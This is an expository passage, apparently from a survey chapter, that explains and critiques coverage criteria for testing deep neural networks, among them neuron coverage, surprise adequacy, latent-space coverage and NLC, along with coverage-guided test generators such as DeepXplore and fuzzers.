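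Because GD is based on volume, it depends on the size of the features as well as the differences between them. Images with features (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are exactly as far apart as the near-duplicates in the example, but they score 0.0001 instead of 0.01. The score also depends on how the features are rescaled. Aghababaeyan and colleagues describe taking each feature's lowest and highest values from the set being scored. With only two images, this would stretch (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the near-duplicates would score 1. Taking the extremes from a larger pool of images avoids the problem.

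Adding an image to a test set can also lower its GD, so GD fails one of Kim and colleagues' conditions for a coverage criterion. Testers can use GD to compare sets of the same size, but not to decide when to stop testing.

### Standard deviation and compression distance

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared GD with two other measures. The simpler is standard deviation, which measures how widely each feature varies around its average and combines the results for all features into one number. It can be higher for two tight groups of images than for a more varied set. If four images have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 on a single feature, the standard deviation is 0.5. If the values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, it is only 0.37, although all four images are different.

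Normalised compression distance relies on the fact that similar files compress well together. For two files that each compress to 1,000 bytes, it is the compressed size of the pair minus 1,000, divided by 1,000. A pair that compresses to 1,050 bytes scores 0.05, and one that compresses to 1,900 bytes scores 0.9. For a larger set S, the basic formula is

(C(S) − smallest C(s)) / largest C(S without s)

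where C is the compressed size and s is any one item in the set. The final score is the highest value that this formula gives for the set or any of its subsets.

To check the three measures, Aghababaeyan and colleagues built sets of 100 images from a single class, such as deer, then replaced some of them with images from more and more classes until all ten were present. Geometric diversity (GD) rose at every step. Standard deviation mostly rose, with occasional dips. Compression distance barely changed, with averages between 0.9895 and 0.9913, and took about an hour per set to compute. The researchers suspected that the features and the compression program were a poor match, and dropped the measure.

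This is a fairly easy test for GD, since VGG-16 was built to distinguish categories of object. It does not show whether GD would detect a change from sunny to foggy photographs of the same objects. GD did correlate modestly with the number of faults in fixed test sets, and a later tool, DeepGD, uses GD to help choose images for labelling.

### Coverage of a learned input space

Most coverage criteria use a network's internals, and Guo and colleagues class only 12.7% of those in their survey as black-box. A black-box criterion needs a way to divide the possible inputs, but nobody can fully specify what photographs of stop signs look like. One solution is to learn the divisions from examples.

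A variational autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent factors, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and pushes the factors towards a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One factor might correspond to the thickness of a handwritten digit and another to its slant, but many factors have no obvious meaning.

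Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, proposed cutting each factor into intervals that hold equal shares of the distribution. With k intervals for each of d factors, there are k^d combinations, and each combination is a cell. The score is

coverage = cells that the tests reach / k^d.

Unlike an uncovered neuron, an empty cell can also show a tester what is missing, because the decoder can turn it into an image. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl gave an example with two factors, each divided into ten intervals. They used a set of 45 handwritten digits that deliberately left out 2s and 6s. The set reached 34 of the 100 cells, and some of the empty cells decoded to 2s and 6s.

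The number of cells soon becomes unmanageable. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) used one autoencoder with 63 useful factors. Cutting each factor into 20 intervals gives more than 10^81 cells, so they count combinations of only a few factors at a time. For example, six factors with 20 intervals each give 64 million full cells. Taking three factors at a time, there are 20 ways to choose the factors and 8,000 combinations of intervals for each choice, or 160,000 combinations in all. A score based on three factors at a time ignores interactions between four or more.

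Dola and colleagues make three other changes. They drop factors that hardly vary from image to image, since most of their intervals would always be empty. They exclude from the total any combination that is too improbable under the bell curves. They also filter out unrealistic images first, because an encoder produces latent factors even for meaningless images.

In their worked example, the filter removes one of four test images, which is entirely black. The other three show simple white shapes. The autoencoder has five useful factors, each divided into four intervals. The tester counts single intervals rather than combinations, so there are 20 to cover. The three images cover 11, a score of 55%, and two more images generated with the decoder cover the other nine. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024) later developed this use of latent combinations into the test generator CIT4DNN.

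### Comparisons with neuron coverage

Byun and Rayadurgam compared their measure with neuron coverage and with neuron boundary coverage, which checks whether activations leave the range seen on the training data. They used 28,000 images of each digit from EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters. Their measure divided each of eight factors into three intervals, giving 6,561 cells.

| Measure | Lowest score for a single digit | Highest score for a single digit | All ten digits | Association with digit |
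|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 73.3% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 0.13 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 0.42 |
| Latent-space coverage | 14.1% | 29.9% | 83.6% | 0.83 |

The last column is Cramér's V, which measures how closely the covered items correspond to the digit shown, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (complete correspondence). A test set with only images of the digit 1 would get almost the same neuron coverage as one with all ten digits. Latent-space coverage would reveal that digits were missing, but its cells still mix digits. The ten single-digit scores add up to about 215%, so an average covered cell contains two or three different digits, and a correct answer on a 4 is little evidence that the network will classify a 9 in the same cell correctly.

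Dola and colleagues tested whether their measure depends more on a test set's variety than on its size. They used dSprites, a set of 737,280 simple images in which the shape, scale, rotation and position of each object are known. In one case, images with two ranges of scale covered about 61% of the combinations. Adding about 12,000 images with a third range raised this to 71%, while adding 221,000 more images with the original two raised it to only 63%. Adding new values had the larger effect in 585 of 750 such comparisons. Rotation was the exception, probably because a square looks the same after every quarter turn.

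Dola and colleagues then filtered out unrealistic images from several test generators and added the rest to full test sets. Latent-space coverage rose more than neuron coverage in all 25 cases. It rose by at least 1% in 20 cases, while one version of surprise coverage did so in 17, but the difference between these two measures was not statistically significant. The comparison slightly favoured latent-space coverage, because they had chosen intervals fine enough to leave at least a fifth of the combinations unreached at the start.

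A measure can respond to new images without helping to find more faults. Dola and colleagues reported correlations of 0.99 or higher between latent-space coverage and the number of failures, but each test set in that experiment contained all of the previous one. Neither coverage nor the number of failures could fall as the sets grew, so adding images in random order would also have produced a correlation close to 1.

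Another experiment by Dola and colleagues is harder to interpret. They split the MNIST test digits into left-leaning and right-leaning ones and compared latent-space coverage with mutation testing, which for networks means training deliberately flawed copies. The left-leaning digits had only 36% coverage, against 59% for the full set, but they detected every flawed copy. Dola and colleagues concluded that mutation testing misses gaps in variety, since none of the planted flaws concerned slant. But the result also shows that the missing variety was not needed to detect these flaws.

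Byun and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on nine networks. They went through a large pool of images in random order and kept each image that raised a given kind of coverage, up to a fixed number. The results depended heavily on the task. On handwritten digits, about 7% of the images selected by latent-space coverage caused failures, compared with 11% of randomly selected ones. On CIFAR-10, latent-space coverage performed much like random selection. On predicting a car's steering angle, it was the best of the coverage measures, and between 31% and 65% of the images it selected caused failures, compared with 16% to 17% for random selection.

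The steering images came from different driving conditions than the training images, so unusual images were probably more likely to cause failures. The first few images selected using neuron coverage had a high failure rate, but selection soon stopped because there were no neurons left to cover. On all nine networks, ranking images by the network's uncertainty found more failures than any coverage measure did.

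### What the scores depend on

Byun (2022) argues in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* that measures independent of the tested network suit the way engineers work, because retraining can change a network completely and invalidate earlier coverage results. A black-box score stays the same after retraining, but it depends on a second network, which has its own limits.

VGG-16 learned its features from everyday photographs, so it might give almost identical features to two medical scans that a doctor would consider very different. GD would then treat the second scan as redundant. Kim and colleagues note that distances between learned features may not match the differences people perceive, and that a varied test set can consist mostly of unusual cases and leave ordinary ones untested.

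Each kind of data needs its own autoencoder, usually trained on the same images as the network under test, so the tester may need access to the training data even though the method is black-box. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) offers neuron coverage, latent-space coverage and several other measures in one tool, but users must supply their own trained autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, Dola and colleagues found 11 useful factors with one autoencoder and 63 with another, and the same test images received different scores. A score of 60% therefore means little unless the tester also reports which autoencoder produced it.

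The filter for unrealistic images can also cause errors. In Dola and colleagues' experiments, it rejected the vast majority of the digit and clothing images that a test generator had altered in brightness. Some of these may have been unreadable, but a brightened digit can still be a valid input, and if the filter rejected it, it would not count toward the test set's measured variety. The filter was also slow, taking about three hours for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. A faster filter cut the total time to about 15 minutes.

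Compression can discard details that the tested network uses. For ImageNet, Dola and colleagues shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels before training the autoencoder, while the networks under test received images of 224 by 224. Each pixel in the small version represents a block of 49 pixels in the larger one, so a few bright pixels that trigger a fault would be almost impossible to detect in the latent factors.

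Adversarial examples are an extreme case. The original image and the altered copy look the same to a person, and may well have similar VGG-16 features and fall in the same latent cell. A black-box measure would then count the copy as adding almost no variety, even though the tested network gets one image right and the other wrong. The two images must produce different activations somewhere in that network, but a tester can use this difference only with white-box access.

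## How neuron coverage is measured

Each white-box coverage criterion computes a score from neuron activations. The simplest criteria check one neuron at a time. Others compare an input's activations with those from the training data, or measure how neurons vary together.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) counts a neuron towards neuron coverage (NC) if its activation exceeds a threshold t, which the tester chooses. The formula in the paper requires the neuron to exceed t on every input, but the text makes clear that one input is enough.

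Pei and colleagues reasoned that each neuron tends to respond to its own feature, such as a nose or a wheel, so tests that activate more neurons exercise more of what the network has learned. They had some evidence for this from a digit classifier with 268 neurons, in which an image activated about 84 on average. Two images of the same digit shared 74 activated neurons, and two images of different digits shared 46. A pair of different digits therefore covered about 121 neurons, compared with about 94 for a pair of the same digit.

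Layers can differ widely in the size of their activations. When they did, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer so that its lowest activation became 0 and its highest became 1. Whether a neuron counts as activated then also depends on the other neurons in its layer. If three neurons output 7, 1 and 12, the rescaled values are 0.55, 0 and 1, and the first neuron passes a threshold of 0.5. If the third neuron had output 20 instead, the first neuron's same output of 7 would be rescaled to 0.32, below the threshold.

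Testers also disagree about what counts as a neuron. For the image classifier ResNet-50, Pei and colleagues counted 94,059 neurons, while Yuan, Pang and Wang counted 27,560 in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, probably because the two groups treated different operations as layers. So 50% coverage could refer to very different sets of neurons. Testers of language models have further choices to make about which parts to count.

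### Ranges and rankings

A single threshold of 5 treats activations of 6 and 600 alike. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, instead ran the training data through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activation. They expected to find faults both inside this range, where the network usually operates, and outside it. Their criteria are:

- k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the tests reach.
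- Neuron boundary coverage, which gives each neuron two regions, one below its training range and one above, and counts the share that the tests reach.
- Strong neuron activation coverage, which counts only the regions above the range.
- Top-k neuron coverage, which gives the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.
- Top-k neuron patterns, which is the number of different combinations of most active neurons, taken across all layers.

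Suppose a network has one layer of three neurons, each with a training range of 0 to 10. Two test inputs give activations of (7, 1, 12) and (2.5, 3, 9).

| Criterion | What the two inputs reach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 5 | Neurons 1 and 3 | 2/3 |
| k-multisection, five sections per neuron | Two sections of neuron 1, two of neuron 2, one of neuron 3 | 5/15 |
| Boundary | The region above neuron 3's range | 1/6 |
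| Strong activation | The region above neuron 3's range | 1/3 |
| Top-1 | Neuron 3, both times | 1/3 |
| Top-2 | Neurons 1 and 3, then neurons 2 and 3 | 3/3 |

Neuron 2's activation never exceeds 5, so it adds nothing to neuron coverage, but its activations of 1 and 3 each count towards k-multisection coverage because they fall in different sections. The activation of 12 is outside the training range, so it counts towards boundary coverage but not k-multisection coverage.

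Some items on a criterion's list may be impossible to reach. If the three neurons are ReLUs, none can output less than zero, so the three regions below the range will stay empty and boundary coverage cannot exceed 3/6. Ma and colleagues' percentages for LeNet-4, a digit classifier with 148 neurons, imply that the 10,000 MNIST test images pushed 20 neurons above their training range but only 7 below it. A similar limit may explain this difference.

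### Surprise adequacy and surprise coverage

Boundary coverage records that an activation left the training range, but not how far outside it went. Range-based criteria also give little information about individual inputs. With five sections per neuron, every input whose activations stay within range scores 1/5. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) wanted a per-input score that would help testers choose between inputs. They put an input's activations in a list, called an activation trace, and measured how unusual the trace is compared with those of the training data.

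The likelihood-based version places a small bell curve around each training trace and averages the curves, which gives an estimate of how densely the training traces fill each region. The score is

LSA = −log(density at the new trace).

With natural logarithms, a density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3 and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9. To save computing time, Kim, Feldt and Yoo used a single layer and left out neurons whose activations hardly varied. For classifiers, they compared an input only with training inputs that the network puts in the same class, since an image can be unusual for a cat but ordinary for an animal.

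The distance-based version is

DSA = a / b

where a is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace in the same predicted class, and b is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class. Suppose a network labels an image "cat", and its trace is 3 units from the nearest cat trace, which is 6 units from the nearest trace of another class. The surprise is 0.5. At 9 units from the same cat trace, it would be 1.5. This version works only for classifiers, because a task such as predicting a steering angle has no classes to compare. A third version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which summarises the training traces by their averages and covariances, so the tester does not have to compare each new input with every training trace.

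Surprise coverage uses these scores to assess a whole test set. The tester chooses an upper limit U, divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets, and calculates the share of buckets that contain at least one test. With a limit of 2 and ten buckets, surprises of 0.5 and 1.5 fill the third and eighth buckets, so the coverage is 2/10. Each test fills at most one bucket, so full coverage needs at least ten tests. An input with a surprise of 2.5 is above the limit and would not increase coverage. Kim, Feldt and Yoo set a limit because an input can be arbitrarily surprising but irrelevant, such as a photograph of a traffic sign given to an animal classifier.

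The score can depend heavily on which layer the tester chooses. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cite a case from the original experiments in which the best layer scored 0.99 at separating unusual inputs from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while another layer of the same network scored 0.82. Their own experiments showed that retraining the same network from a different random start can also change the results considerably. A tester may therefore have to choose a new layer, and perhaps a new upper limit, after each retraining.

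### Connections and combinations

Causality-aware coverage, introduced in 2023, counts connections between neurons. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, describe it as treating the network as a causal graph, with neurons as points and the connections between neighbouring layers as arrows. The score is the share of arrows that a tester could recover from the test data alone:

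coverage = connections recovered from the tests / connections in the network.

To check a connection from neuron x to neuron y, the program first reduces the influence of the other neurons that feed into y, because they may vary together with x. It shrinks each one's activation by that neuron's share of the group's total absolute covariance with x. If two other neurons have covariances of 3 and 1 with x, the program reduces the first neuron's activation by 75% and the second's by 25%. It then recalculates y and tests statistically whether x and the new y are independent. If they are not, the connection counts as covered. A connection can stay uncovered because x varied too little in the tests for its effect on y to be detected. Ren and colleagues checked three layers, which earlier work had found to be enough.

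Other criteria are based on several neurons together. Sign-sign coverage requires two inputs that change the sign of only one neuron in a layer and also change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. This resembles the strict coverage rule for aviation software. Combinatorial coverage measures how many of the possible on-off combinations of t neurons in a layer the tests produce. Cluster-based coverage counts clusters of activations, starting a new one whenever an input's activations are further than a set distance from all existing clusters. Neuron path coverage uses gradients to trace the neurons that matter most to a decision through the layers, and measures how much the paths differ.

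### Saturation, settings and cost

Tests quickly reach full coverage under coarse criteria. Yuan and colleagues found that with a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone gave a ResNet 100% neuron coverage. Starting from nine images, DeepXplore reached full coverage of a digit classifier, apart from its fully connected layers, in about seven seconds. Once coverage is full, it can't be used to tell a good additional test from a useless one.

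Saturation also helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Pei and colleagues found that different digits activate noticeably different neurons, but they measured the difference before coverage had saturated. Byun and Rayadurgam found almost the same neuron coverage for 28,000 images of one digit as for all ten digits together. Any two images of a 1 leave many neurons inactive, but thousands of them together will probably activate nearly every neuron that a 4 or a 9 would.

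Raising the threshold slows saturation, but no single threshold suits both digit classifiers and ImageNet classifiers. With the threshold at 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that ten random images covered between 26% and 33% of the neurons in their digit classifiers, but at most 1.5% in their ImageNet classifiers. Ma and colleagues' results for LeNet-4 on the 10,000 MNIST test images show that the other criteria are just as sensitive to their settings.

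| Criterion | Settings | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection | 1,000 or 10,000 sections | 70.4%, 39.7% |
| Boundary | Training range as recorded, or widened by half or one standard deviation | 9.1%, 0.7%, 0.3% |
| Strong activation | As for boundary coverage | 13.5%, 1.4%, 0.7% |
| Top-k coverage | k = 1, 2 or 3 | 62.2%, 79.1%, 85.1% |
| Top-k patterns | k = 1, 2 or 3 | 787, 6,190 and 9,301 patterns |

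A test reaches at most one section of each neuron's range, so the more sections there are, the more tests a high score requires. With 10,000 sections, 10,000 tests would reach only about 63% of them even if activations were spread uniformly at random over the range. The 39.7% in the table therefore partly reflects the size of the test set.

Coverage under a very fine criterion can amount to a count of the tests. On ResNet-50, Ma and colleagues found 4,999 patterns among 5,000 images at every setting of k. Yuan and colleagues made 10,000 copies in total from 100 CIFAR-10 images, adding slight random noise. With k at 10, each copy had its own pattern on all three networks they tried, so the copies scored the same as 10,000 different photographs.

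There is little guidance on choosing settings, and settings that work for one network can fail on another. For cluster-based coverage, Yuan and colleagues found that a distance of 10 suited a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the same distance put every input in its own cluster, so they increased it a hundredfold.

The criteria also differ greatly in how long they take to compute. Yuan and colleagues timed them on a ResNet with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table includes NLC, their own criterion.

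| Criterion | Seconds | Main work for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, boundary and strong activation coverage | 2.3 to 2.4 | One or two comparisons per neuron |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 3.6 | Ranking the neurons in each layer |
| NLC | 4.4 | Updating a table of covariances for each layer |
| k-multisection coverage | 8.3 | Finding the section for each neuron |
| Surprise coverage, Mahalanobis version | 14.3 | Comparing with a summary of the training data |
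| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 37.3 | Comparing with the training traces |
| Cluster-based coverage | 75.9 | Comparing with every existing cluster |
| Top-k neuron patterns | 431.5 | Comparing with the patterns already seen |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 432.5 | Comparing with the training traces |

The gap widens on larger datasets. On ImageNet, with over a million training images, the distance-based version took more than 12 hours for one test set, while the faster criteria took minutes. The Mahalanobis version is faster than the distance-based one but needs a table of covariances for each class. For ResNet-50 and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, those tables hold about 760 billion numbers, or 3 terabytes at four bytes each. The number of combinations in combinatorial coverage grows even faster. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million on-off combinations of two neurons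 and 1.3 billion of three.

Better programming can reduce the computation time. Yuan and colleagues sped up existing criteria more than a hundredfold by replacing loops with matrix operations. Weiss and colleagues cut the time for surprise adequacy by up to 97% without changing the scores, then reduced it further by using only a sample of the training data. One of their methods drops a training trace if another trace of the same class lies within a small distance ε, because this changes the distance to the nearest remaining trace by at most ε. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) report in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* that sampling makes surprise adequacy practical even on ImageNet.

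### The dispute over NLC

Yuan and colleagues thought that thresholds and buckets were the underlying problem, and set out eight requirements for a better criterion.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Describe activations as continuous numbers | On-off states discard most of the information |
| Measure correlations between neurons | Neurons in a layer process features jointly |
| Describe how a layer's outputs are distributed | An input produces a distribution of outputs, not a path through the code |
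| Take density into account | Common behaviour forms dense regions and rare behaviour falls in sparse ones |
| Allow the use of training data | Training data reflects what the network has learned |
| Use matrix operations | Graphics processors run them quickly |
| Update cheaply with each new test | Test generators add inputs a few at a time |
| Have no settings to tune | Scores vary with the settings, and testers have little basis for choosing them |

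They judged that no earlier criterion met the first requirement and that only three partly met the second. Their own criterion, neural coverage (NLC), met all eight, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they wrote the requirements.

NLC starts from variance, which is the average squared distance of a neuron's activations from their mean. For each pair of neurons, it uses the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a layer of m neurons, the score is

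NLC_layer = (sum of the absolute values of all variances and covariances) / m²

where each pair counts twice, once in each order. The score for the network is the sum over all layers.

In the earlier example, the activations (7, 1, 12) and (2.5, 3, 9) give variances of 5.06, 1 and 2.25. The covariances are −2.25 for neurons 1 and 2, 3.38 for neurons 1 and 3, and −1.5 for neurons 2 and 3. The variances add up to 8.31, and the absolute covariances, each counted twice, add up to 14.25. Dividing the total of 22.56 by 9 gives a score of about 2.5.

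To test whether NLC reflects variety, Yuan and colleagues compared the real CIFAR-10 test images with two sets of noisy copies of 100 of those images. One set was the same size as the test set, and the other was ten times as large. They argued that a good criterion should rank the real images first and the smaller set of copies last. On a ResNet, NLC did this, scoring the real images 1.03, the larger set of copies 0.47 and the smaller set 0.05. k-multisection coverage with 100 sections ranked the real images last. The real images raised coverage by 8.5 percentage points beyond what the training data had reached, while each set of copies raised it by about 27.

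Kim, Humbatova and colleagues challenged both the criterion and this test in their 2026 review. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had earlier proposed a rival measure, surprise adequacy. The reviewers' main objection is that NLC fails their own conditions for a coverage criterion, which are that adding a test never lowers coverage, the order of the tests doesn't affect it, and its maximum is known. The eight requirements don't include these conditions.

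They illustrated the first two with a single neuron. Two tests with activations of +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original tests and may add useful borderline cases.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed that variance can fall, and proposed updating the score only when a new test raises it. But the same four tests can then get different scores depending on their order. If +10 and −10 come first, the score stays at 100, because adding +5 and −5 would lower it. If +5 and −5 come first, the score is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

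The score in this example also saturates. Activations between −10 and +10 cannot have a variance above 100, which the first two tests already reach, so no further test within that range can raise this neuron's score. Maximising variance therefore rewards tests that produce the two extremes, but not tests that produce values in between.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues then shuffled real test sets 20 times on each of three networks. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Differences of this size could reverse the ranking of two test sets with similar scores, but they would not change the outcome of Yuan and colleagues' ImageNet comparison, in which the real images scored at least 14 times as high as the noisy copies.

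The two groups also disagree about whether a coverage score needs a maximum. Yuan and colleagues argue that no test set can reveal everything about a network, so a score of 100% would be misleading. They suggest that developers raise NLC as high as they can, and treat a score that has stopped rising as a sign that the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that developers still would not know when to stop. A score can also level off because the test generator has stopped producing new kinds of input. They see a trade-off, because dividing activations into a fixed list of regions guarantees all three properties but conflicts with the requirements that measurement be continuous and need no settings.

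They also question whether noisy copies are always less varied. Averaged over all images, the activations from noisy copies of 100 random images closely matched those from the full CIFAR-10 test set. The activations from copies of 100 images in a single cluster differed from the test set's about 200 times as much. So whether the assumed ranking holds depends on how the tester picks the images and measures variety. A small experiment with deliberately flawed networks raised similar doubts about another of Yuan and colleagues' assumed rankings. These results weaken Yuan and colleagues' evidence for NLC, but they don't show that noisy copies make good tests, because two test sets with similar average activations can still reveal different faults.

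Another objection is that NLC adds up the absolute values of covariances, so different patterns can get the same score. Suppose three neurons each have a variance of 4. In one test set, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, and so do neurons 2 and 3. In another, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values in the covariance matrix add up to 16 in both cases. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest using the matrix's determinant instead, which is 56 for the first pattern and 48 for the second. Geometric diversity also uses a determinant.

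The two formulas can rank test sets in opposite orders. If two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0, NLC is 0.5 and the determinant is 1. If their covariance rises to 0.9, NLC rises to 0.95 while the determinant falls to 0.19. NLC is therefore higher when tests make neurons rise and fall together, while the determinant is lower because much of that movement is redundant.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant would not solve the other problems. For a single neuron it equals the variance, so it would still fall from 100 to 62.5 in their example. It also has no maximum and takes longer to compute. It is zero if any neuron in the layer never varies, or if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are tests, which would make it useless for small test sets on large networks.

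Adding up the layers also means that those with large activations can dominate the total. Covariances grow with the square of the activations, so a layer whose activations are ten times as large has a hundred times the influence. In the experiments by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, the last layer accounted for over 89% of the total score on every network and dataset, although Yuan and colleagues had intended NLC to reflect all layers. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues accept that one could defend this, since later layers represent more meaningful features and users of surprise adequacy often choose the last layer too. They recommend reporting each layer separately, much as code coverage tools report each file. But one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, which leaves the tester without an overall ranking.

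## Generating tests to raise neuron coverage

A test generator can aim to raise a coverage score by altering existing inputs and favouring changes that activate uncovered neurons. This approach assumes that tests that raise coverage are also more likely to reveal errors, as Guo and colleagues state in their survey. Checking this assumption requires running the same generator with and without the coverage target, on the same starting inputs and budget, but few studies have done so.

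### DeepXplore's joint objective

DeepXplore needs at least two networks trained for the same task. It starts with an unlabelled seed image that all of them assign to the same class, c. It picks one network at random and tries to change the image so that this network assigns it to a different class while the others still assign it to c. It does this by repeating four steps.

1. Pick a neuron that no test has activated so far.
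2. Calculate how each pixel affects the objective: (sum of the other networks' confidences in c) − λ1 × (the picked network's confidence in c) + λ2 × (the neuron's activation).
3. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises the objective, within limits that keep it realistic.
4. If the networks now disagree, save the image, record which neurons it activated and go on to the next seed.

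Suppose three networks each have a confidence of 0.9 in "car", and λ1 is 1. The confidence terms then sum to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If the picked network's confidence falls to 0.2 while the others stay the same, the sum rises to 1.6. If the neuron's activation also rises from 0 to 0.5, the coverage term adds 0.05 when λ2 is 0.1, the value Pei and colleagues used in their main image experiments. It adds 0.5 when λ2 is 1.

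DeepXplore uses disagreement between the networks as its oracle. From 2,000 seeds, it found between 827 and 1,996 disagreements for each image network. These counts do not show that coverage helped, because the confidence terms in its objective would produce disagreements even without the coverage term.

Pei and colleagues tested the coverage term separately by running DeepXplore three times on 2,000 handwritten digits with the term's weight, λ2, set to 0, and again with it set to 1.

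| Run | Disagreements, term off | Term on | Neuron coverage, term off | Term on | Diversity, term off | Term on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% | 237.9 | 283.3 |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% | 194.6 | 253.2 |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% | 170.8 | 182.7 |

The coverage term reduced the number of disagreements by about 12% overall. It raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and diversity by 7% to 30%. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile, because a generator can produce many disagreements with the same root cause by making tiny changes to one image.

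The argument is reasonable, but the diversity measure does not test it. The measure adds up the pixel differences between each generated image and its seed, so it shows how much the images changed, not how much they differ from one another. The experiment also allowed only lighting changes, so a higher score mostly means that DeepXplore brightened or darkened the digits more, which does not necessarily reveal more faults.

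When Pei and colleagues raised λ2, the weight on coverage, from 0.5 to 3, the search also took longer to find its first disagreement on all five of their datasets. The time rose by 11% for Android apps and from 0.09 to 0.25 seconds for PDF files. They did find that retraining digit classifiers with 100 DeepXplore images improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than retraining with random or adversarial images. However, they did not retrain with images generated without the coverage term, so the gain may come from the search for disagreements rather than from coverage.

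### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing is an older technique from software testing, in which a program makes many random changes to valid inputs and watches for failures. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter apply it to neural networks. Unlike DeepXplore, they do not need gradients, only a record of the activations. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, built on DeepHunter and used this loop:

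1. Put correctly classified images in a queue of seeds.
2. Pick a seed and alter it, for instance by adding fog, rain or blur, or by changing the brightness.
3. Run the network on the altered image, called a mutant, and calculate coverage.
4. If the network misclassifies the mutant, save it as a failure. If the answer is still right and coverage has risen, add the mutant to the queue. Otherwise discard it.
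5. Repeat until the queue is empty or the budget runs out.

Coverage lets the fuzzer build on earlier inputs. If a slightly foggy image activates a new neuron, the fuzzer returns it to the queue and can add blur to it later. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares this with ordinary fuzzers, which keep an input when it triggers a jump in the code that no earlier input triggered.

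The tools differ in how they pick the next seed. TensorFuzz chooses at random among the five newest entries in the queue and one entry drawn from the whole queue. DeepHunter lowers a seed's probability each time it uses that seed, down to a fixed minimum. Vekariya and colleagues found that 7% of the original seeds led to a failure under TensorFuzz's rule, compared with 65% under DeepHunter's. Under their own rule, which caps the number of mutants per original seed, 78% did. A fuzzer that keeps returning to a few seeds may produce many failures from few faults.

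Vekariya and colleagues compared seven coverage criteria on four image datasets, with 15,000 rounds of fuzzing each. Retraining on the failures raised accuracy on unseen mutants by an average of 78 percentage points, with modest differences between criteria. Fuzzing time varied much more, averaging about two hours with the fastest criterion, which measures how far images lie from the centre of their class in the network's last layer. It averaged about 19 hours with neuron coverage and more than two days with k-multisection coverage.

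If seven different guides give similar results, those results may come mostly from the mutations. An unguided run with the same mutations could have settled this, but the study did not include one.

### Choosing which neurons to activate

Some generators follow gradients, as DeepXplore does, but test a single network using known labels. They pick a few neurons, change the image to raise those neurons' activations, and continue from the new image if it increases coverage. In *Effective White-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Neuron-Selection Strategy*, Lee, Cha and colleagues (2020) argued that no fixed rule for picking neurons works well on every network. Their tool, Adapt, learns a rule during testing.

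Adapt describes each neuron by 29 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is in the last quarter of the layers or has never been activated. A rule gives each feature a weight between −1 and 1, and a neuron's score is the sum of the weights of its features. If "last quarter" has a weight of 0.6 and "among the most often activated" has a weight of −0.4, a neuron with only these two features scores 0.2. Adapt raises the activations of the ten highest-scoring neurons. It tries many rules, keeps those that achieved the most coverage, and mixes their weights to create new rules.

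Lee and colleagues gave every tool ten minutes per seed for small networks and an hour for large ones. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average number of adversarial examples per seed. The second is the number of different wrong labels, added up over all seeds.

| How the tool picks neurons | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule (Adapt) | 951 / 73 | 3,975 / 109 | 5,301 / 265 | 1,925 / 15 |
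| At random | 192 / 38 | 225 / 39 | 1,135 / 56 | 713 / 10 |
| Never activated before (DeepXplore's rule) | 30 / 26 | 39 / 37 | 695 / 25 | 659 / 10 |
| Most often activated (one of DLFuzz's rules) | 542 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 4,713 / 9 | 598 / 8 |
| No gradients (TensorFuzz) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

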